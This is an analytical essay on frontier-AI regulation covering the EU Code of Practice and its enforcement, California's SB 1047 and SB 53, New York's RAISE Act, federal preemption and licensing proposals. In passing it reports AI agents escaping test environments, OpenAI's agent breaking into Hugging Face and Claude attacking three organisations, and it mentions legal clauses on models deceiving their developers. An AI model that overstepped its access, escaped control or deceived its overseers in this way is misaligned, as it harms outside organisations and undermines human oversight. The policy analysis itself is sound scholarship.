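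The protesters got part of what they wanted. The final text requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they search for further systemic risks, but discrimination did not return to the list that everyone must assess. The other four risks stayed on the list, including manipulation, which the position paper had proposed making optional on the ground that it depends on how a product uses the model.

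### Did the companies dominate?

The charge that providers had privileged access rests mainly on the workshops. Providers had their own sessions with the chairs in each round, from 23 October 2024 onwards, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Some 350 other organisations could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in the large meetings these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs would answer, and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Its sources said the AI Office promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

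Access may have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown them the latest text when others could not see it. Paul Nemitz had until recently been a principal adviser at the Commission, so the accusation deserves some weight, although the article was written to encourage the Commission to stand firm. Nemitz and Oueslati also explained that the companies had leverage because they could threaten not to sign, and officials had come to measure the Code's success by its signatures.

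Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest among the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the Code. Christoph Demmke, a public management scholar, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. Their summaries could shape what a busy chair read, but this gave them less power than writing the text would have.

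The US government also pressed the Commission through its Mission to the EU, which wrote in April 2025 to object to the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Fortune (2025) had already reported that lawmakers feared the Commission would give in to combined pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but a company with a dozen policy staff and a private workshop depends less on numbers for influence.

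The drafters defended themselves partly on procedural grounds, saying that they were independent, had no financial stake, and had explained after each major change which objections they had tried to meet. The Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees", those who would have to carry it out. When the final version came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter said that it had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and that they thought it was the best framework of its kind in the world. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

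The defence is stronger for evaluation than for the rest of the Code. One non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright, where the third draft reduced several firm duties to reasonable efforts. The people drafting the safety chapter were also unusually hard to sway on this point. Several had spent years arguing for independent tests or building institutes to run them. Companies had better access than anyone else, but the drafters they lobbied already had views and understood the subject without the companies' help.

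### Signatures

The drafters missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and submitted the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* describes a last round of workshops on 2 and 3 July and a letter in which more than 40 academics and organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, opposed industry pressure. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Commission and the member states then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

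Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Accounts of Meta's decision differ. Nemitz and Oueslati date the refusal to February 2025, months before the final text was published. Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta's chief lobbyist demanded significant changes as a condition of signing. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that Meta was still undecided the day after publication. Meta announced its refusal a week later. The February statement therefore looks more like a bargaining position than a settled decision.

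Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act, so it has to show by other means that it evaluates its models properly, which could take more work. Signing gives a company a known way to comply, which probably won more signatures than any late concession on testing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone. It received information from the companies and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues about their risk assessments. Its full powers began on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, an implementing regulation came into force that governs how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and evaluates the model. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

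The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of advanced models and covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation.

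A year after the Code's publication, Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act itself. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists in Lisbon that anyone with a very capable model must have external experts test it. That requirement comes from the expert-drafted Code, not the Act, and the industry had fought it by pointing to the recital that permits internal testing. Meta, which never signed the Code, would have the best grounds to challenge Virkkunen's reading in court.

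By then the office had more urgent matters to deal with, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and more on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The spring 2025 position paper had asked the drafters to remove any duty to report near-misses, on the ground that such reporting would waste resources.

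It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October that the law regulates models on the market, and these were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies could dispute that in court. The Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment, which would bring the case back to the duties that the Code elaborates.

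On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI had predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. After four months, the Commission has asked many questions but has not issued any fines.

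### Testing by agreement

Britain and the United States began testing frontier models before the EU did, and without a statute. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, to do that work. In August 2024 its American counterpart, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. CAISI has since reached agreements with three more developers, and President Trump's order of June 2026 made pre-release access more formal but kept it voluntary.

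Under these agreements, the institute and the company set the evaluation requirement together. Government scientists choose and run many of the tests, and they can change a test in a week, whereas the Code's drafters would have needed another round of comments. But a company can limit the time and access it grants, or release the model regardless of the results. Outsiders influenced the second draft of the Code through 354 survey responses, but they had no comparable opportunity to comment on the agreements.

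The British government meant to replace this arrangement with a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms without naming a bill. Ministers said the law would make the voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute independence from government. Early in 2025 they held the bill back, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By that summer they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the testing rules until the much more heated copyright dispute could be settled. The government has kept postponing the bill, and the institute still depends on the companies' consent.

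Delay suits the companies because they can't break a duty that doesn't yet exist. It may also suit the institute, which depends on good relations with the companies for its access and could lose some of that access if it became an enforcer.

### A large meeting with a small audience

The Code had far more participants than most technical rules, but there is little sign that the public noticed. The first draft received 354 responses, many from professional organisations, in a union of about 450 million people. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even people who praised the open process found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier. Press reports concentrated on disputes over lobbying, the letter from Washington and who would sign, rather than on requirements such as when a company must hire an outside evaluator.

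This process is closest to Gormley's board room, where specialists and officials settle complex questions with little public attention. Unlike in the usual picture, the specialists who wrote the requirements did not work for the industry. Politicians intervened, as they would in Gormley's operating room, but mostly over rights and child protection, which are easier to explain than evaluation methods.

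The results fit Culpepper's theory less well, because companies did not do best on the most obscure clauses. They failed to make outside evaluation voluntary but won the change they wanted on discrimination, an issue that campaigners and members of parliament understood well. Timing explains some of this, because the loudest protests came after the change had appeared in the third draft. The drafters' priorities probably explain more, since they had a strong professional commitment to outside testing and a respectable legal reason to give way on discrimination.

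## What happened when state legislatures took up frontier AI?

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while the EU was still finishing its AI Act. The bill raised many of the questions that the European Code of Practice later dealt with, such as who tests a model and what happens after a bad result. In California, elected legislators had to vote on the answers. They passed SB 1047, which was strict, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed the much lighter SB 53, and New York then rewrote its own law to resemble it.

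### SB 1047 and its amendments

Wiener's early version already put duties on developers of powerful models and on the companies that supply the computing power, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The fullest version dates from June. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes it, a developer would have had to take these steps:

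1. Before training, write a safety protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and make sure it can shut the model down.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause such harm, add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable.
3. From 2028, also obtain a certificate of compliance before release from a private auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division, a new state body.
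4. After release, certify its compliance to the Division every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The committee's staff denied that this was a "state-sponsored licensing regime". Individual models would not have needed an official's approval, but a company could not legally have released one without the certificate, so auditors chosen by the state would have had much of a licensing authority's power.

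The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the serious opposition came over the summer. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) describe a split within the AI community. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while many start-ups, investors and academics opposed it, so legislators had no expert consensus to follow.

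Anthropic's requests are the best documented. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered its support if legislators let each company decide what went into its safety protocol and penalized companies for poor protocols mainly after a catastrophe. It also wanted them to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have had no experience of building frontier models. Anthropic argued that AI safety science was too young for officials to know which precautions worked, and that its own policy had proved full of ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product.

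On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the Division and the criminal penalties for perjury from the bill, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety, as Pluribus News reported. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required "reasonable care" where the June version had required reasonable assurance. It still required a yearly audit, now starting in 2026, but a company no longer needed an auditor's certificate to release a model. It also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

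Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version was about halfway between its own proposal and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Legislators had not made every change the company wanted. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though Anthropic had asked for 15 days. They also kept the requirement that cloud companies check their customers and the whistleblower protections for contractors.

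Anthropic influenced the final amendments, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that misreadings of the text spread by critics did too. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still opposed the bill after the amendments, thanking the Assembly for the improvements but telling its speaker that "substantial problems" remained. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15.

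### What the polls asked

Both sides commissioned or cited polls, and the results depended heavily on the wording. All four polls in the table questioned Californians in 2024.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards; no objections mentioned | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, July | Testing and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
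| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, fines for small start-ups, and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, September | Safety duties, audits, a new board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) asked whether companies should test for dangers such as AI systems that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. It is hard to answer no to a question worded that way. Four months later, Economic Security Project Action, whose Californian affiliate was one of the bill's sponsors, used nearly the same wording in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

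*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) leaned the other way. Before the question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The American Prospect criticised this wording and linked the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

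The figure for the fines was defensible. The maximum penalty was 10% of a model's cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train:

first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million

later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

But a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is not a small start-up. The question about a new agency went out of date three days after the last interview, when legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division.

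The most careful poll on SB 1047 used a questionnaire written jointly by Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at the Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that support led by 62% to 25% after a short description with one set of arguments from each side. After longer arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people in each camp, the lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%.

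The falling lead (37 points, then 26, then 15) suggests that support weakens as voters hear more of the case against, but the three questions differ, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Support was fairly steady in the other polls that presented both sides or asked about the bill as written. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support in July, and AIPI's *Poll* on Anthropic's proposed changes found 65% in August. Californians probably leaned towards the bill, but a one-sided question could reverse the result, as Canes-Wrone and de Marchi's findings would suggest.

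Poll results also differed on who should regulate. Rosenblatt found that 51% preferred federal rules and 25% state rules. When Colson and Ball asked what California should do if Congress stayed inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead and 34% preferred to leave it to Washington. A governor reading these polls in September 2024 could have found support for either signing or vetoing the bill.

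### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

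The objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones supports a broader law, while the objection about basic functions supports a narrower one. Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, so he did not reject state regulation as such. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

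On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that leading researchers would help California develop AI safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of the three people he chose to lead the work, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly argued against the bill that August. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

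### The expert report and SB 53

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the group's report, took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The reviewers included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both helped lead the drafting of the EU's code.

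The final version of the report came out in June 2025 and made it much easier for Wiener to try again. Until then, SB 53 had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added a requirement that developers publish safety protocols, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have encouraged him to go ahead. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite the report by name. Newsom could hardly dismiss advice he had commissioned, and opponents could no longer say the state had acted without consulting experts.

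Senator Scott Wiener's office also presented the bill as something the companies had already accepted, saying that it codified the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument was good politics, but it limited the bill, because a law that only codifies voluntary commitments requires little more of the companies that keep them.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 again in early September (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030. The new text came out less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate held its final vote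 two days after the hearing. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above the compute threshold that cost over $100 million to train, and large fine-tuned versions | Models above the same threshold; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Testing | Developer must test before release and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must publish how it assesses risks and a summary of the results; no set standard |
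| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which approves new thresholds proposed by a state agency | None; the emergency services office receives reports and the technology department advises the legislature |

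Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it ignored small, dangerous models, mattered little in the end. He signed SB 53, which puts its main duties on even fewer companies, though those duties are much lighter. Perhaps he minded a narrow scope less in a law about disclosure than in one that could block a release, but the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

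SB 53 also granted Anthropic the requests that legislators had refused in 2024. It gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and did not require cloud companies to check their customers. Anthropic supported the bill, though it had warned in an August 2024 letter that if a law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, and SB 1047 would have let courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol. SB 53 has no such clause. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, but that framework may contain very few commitments.

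SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers theft or loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California when its agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, unless the agent had also deceived the company in that way.

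Culpepper's theory explains part of this. The industry won its last concessions on SB 53 in a few days, on clauses that few voters could have known about. But it had also won large concessions on SB 1047, and then the veto, while newspapers were covering the bill closely.

### New York, Illinois and the spread of the text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few days before the California experts published their report. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had borrowed heavily from SB 1047. Their bill barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and gave them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the amounts SB 1047's percentages would give for a $100 million model. The sponsors had already removed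 a requirement for an annual outside audit.

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Kathy Hochul signed the act this way in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also made the act apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California, instead of those that had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

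Hochul's version is still stricter than SB 53 in two ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline from California's failed bill, which California later extended to 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, whereas California has no dedicated regulator. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining large companies, but not AI models.

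In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed Illinois and New York as states considering published safety protocols and annual third-party audits. Only Illinois kept a requirement for outside evaluation, in the law it enacted in 2026. Voters were paying more attention to AI by then, which would fit Culpepper's theory, but one state is weak evidence. Illinois legislators also had fewer new clauses to defend, because the first two laws had made the rest of the bill familiar.

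In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate debated similar rules as part of an economic development bill. The bill would require major developers to write safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider matters such as outside auditors. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that three-quarters of voters in a MassInc poll favoured the rules.

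When states copy each other's laws, companies can prepare one framework and one set of reports for several states. Copying also makes the first state's choices very influential. California's legislators hurriedly chose $500 million and $1 million in September. New York adopted both figures three months later, and few of the people who live under these rules had any chance to comment on them.

### The attempts to stop state laws

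In May 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Hardly anyone outside Washington noticed at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

The ban would have covered far more than frontier models. States already had laws on deepfakes, on AI in hiring and insurance, and on imitations of singers' voices, and many were working on rules to protect children from chatbots. Each of these measures had its own supporters. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's groups and musicians asked Congress to drop the ban. The ban's supporters answered that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

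Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by making it a condition for some federal broadband money. Tennessee's music industry had won a state law against voice imitation, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with exceptions for child safety. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole ban. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

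The senators were voting for their states' right to protect children, artists and consumers, and against a favour to large technology companies. Their vote does not show support for frontier regulation, because most of them had no state frontier law to defend and some disliked the idea of one. As Schattschneider would have expected, the side that was losing brought in the public by talking about subjects that people already cared about.

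Republican leaders tried again that autumn. They considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up. On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" laws and restrict some broadband funding for states that had them. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave child safety laws alone, a concession to the people who had defeated the ban in July.

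An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. By contrast, California had already provided for a federal standard in SB 53, which lets the state's emergency services office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if they are at least as strict.

### How AI became partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state AI politics before legislatures took up frontier models. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also traced state debates from 2019 to 2022 over AI in bail decisions, hiring, insurance pricing and facial recognition.

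The two parties agreed on a good deal at that time. Among the legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Making companies assess the risks of certain AI products was supported by 45%, again with little difference. The parties disagreed about method, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did.

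Only about 2% of those invited replied, and none were from California. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so any percentage reported for Democrats could be off by about 15 points. The large gaps between the parties are more reliable than the small ones, and much of the argument relies on the case studies.

Jacobson and colleagues call a tactic they found in these debates "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habitual arguments that surrounds a subject such as insurance or policing. AI touches many subjects, so a bill's sponsors can choose the one where they expect the least resistance. Unlike Baumgartner and Jones's venue shoppers, they may stay in the same institution and change what the argument is about.

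In 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican representative in Idaho, sponsored a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. He and his allies first argued that the software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then shifted their argument to secrecy and the government's use of technology, dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased, and won unanimous support. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped draft the bill.

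In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that some employers also report applicants' race, and a group of Republicans voted against the proposal. A Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021. The next year, some Colorado Republicans supported a stricter bill on facial recognition, after six academics had spoken or written in favour of it and the industry had sent almost nobody.

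Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI became partisan as legislators tied it to issues the parties already disagreed on, as developers organised their lobbying, and as bills moved from disclosure to stronger duties. They suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans could accept disclosure rules to head off stricter ones, while Democrats accepted them as a first step.

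SB 53 followed this pattern on a smaller scale. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 when it was still about whistleblowers and public computing. After Wiener added duties for developers, the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), even though legislators had just weakened those duties. Trump's order also fits this account. To show what was wrong with state AI laws, it cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. That issue had divided the parties in Colorado and Illinois, so the law was a much more useful target than a compute threshold would have been.

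The theory fits the moratorium less well, because almost every senator of both parties ended up on the same side. Blackburn and the attorneys general did something like subsystem shopping when they moved the argument from innovation to children and states' rights, but they chose subjects that united the parties. In July 2025, public attention briefly made AI less partisan.

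## How did licensing go from proposal to informal practice in the United States?

In 2023, the head of OpenAI recommended licensing to the US Senate, and two senators from opposite parties drew up a plan for it. By 2024, American legislators were avoiding the word "licensing", and the committee staff who analysed SB 1047 denied that it applied to the bill.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Kennedy then asked whether Altman, whose own company the agency would regulate, would be qualified to administer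 such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

The industry was divided over licensing. Microsoft endorsed licences for highly capable models later that month, while Google preferred to leave AI regulation to existing agencies. IBM's witness at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest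 rules, meant to prevent regulatory capture. The framework did not become law.

### The case for licensing and the objections

The main argument for licensing is that some mistakes can't be undone. A fine after a disaster comes too late for the victims, and the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Competition also pushes developers to release models before they finish testing, because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. Licensing makes all of them wait. Governments already approve new medicines and aircraft designs in advance for similar reasons. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that helped popularise compute thresholds, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, and its writers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

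AI companies' support for licensing made critics suspicious. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that large AI companies wanted a government-protected cartel, a motive Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Supporters replied that a high compute threshold would spare small start-ups. It would help the next tier of developers less, because they would reach the threshold just as the leaders had learned how to deal with the regulator.

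Another objection is that officials don't know enough to decide. An agency that can't judge a model will either approve everything or hold up safe products, and it will probably rely on the applicants' own experts. The usual reply is that governments can pay to hire experts. American drug regulators get nearly half their budget from fees on the companies they supervise, though an agency funded this way has a reason to keep its applicants happy.

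Open models are harder to fit into a licensing system because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and retrain it, and the developer can't promise that users will follow the licence's conditions. Critics therefore feared that licensing would ban open models in practice. Supporters answered that the best reason to check a model before its release is that nobody can reverse the release. Neither side addressed foreign developers, whose published models Americans can download whatever a US regulator decides.

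The last objection concerns free speech. American courts distrust prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a final ruling.

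Supporters of licensing reply that a model is also a working tool, and courts have let governments regulate what software does even when its code counts as speech. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, officials who license speech must decide quickly, and courts must be able to review refusals promptly. A licensing law with public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that left the decision entirely to an official's discretion.

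By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### China made approval routine

China had meanwhile introduced something close to licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Research and internal use are exempt.

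A company sends its test results and information about its training data to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the model before the national office makes a decision. Officially this is a filing, not a licence, but a company that wants to avoid trouble waits for the registration before it launches. A technical standard published in 2024 sets pass marks. For example, testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

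The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and publishes lists of them. These approvals are evidence against the idea that licensing must leave only a few very large companies in business, and they show that an agency can learn to process applications in bulk. But much of the testing concerns political content, so the system is also an example of the censorship that American critics feared.

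### How American practice changed in 2026

The United States reached its own form of approval through eight decisions, which rested on very different authority.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided | Legal authority | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Limited release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | None needed | The company's announcement |
| 21 May | Trump drops a draft order | Trump, after a call from David Sacks | Presidential power over federal agencies | A leaked draft and Trump's remarks |
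| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Trump | Presidential power over federal agencies | The full text, but not the test or threshold |
| 12 June | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control law | Anthropic's account of the letter |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of White House offices | None cited | OpenAI's statement and press leaks |
| By 1 August | Framework for testing models | Several departments, including the Treasury and the NSA's parent department | Executive Order 14409 | Only that officials had finished it |
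| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump and six companies | None | The full text |
| 3 December | Deadlines for hiring auditors | The Super Intelligence Force and the same companies | None | A list of dates on X |

### Claude Mythos and the abandoned order

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said it had no plan to release the model to the public. It gave more than 40 companies access under the name Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before criminals found the same flaws. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives together to warn them. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it soon patched.

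Some researchers doubted that Mythos was so exceptional, because much smaller models could identify one of its best-known discoveries. Even so, Mythos made a gap in the law clearer to officials in Washington than any test result on paper had. Anthropic had withheld the model voluntarily, and officials had no law they could use if the next developer decided to release one like it.

The first response was more testing. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes them as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The page with the details then disappeared from a government website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the department and the White House didn't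 immediately explain why.

Officials were also drafting an executive order. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning to pass on the industry's worry that voluntary review would become de facto licensing and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

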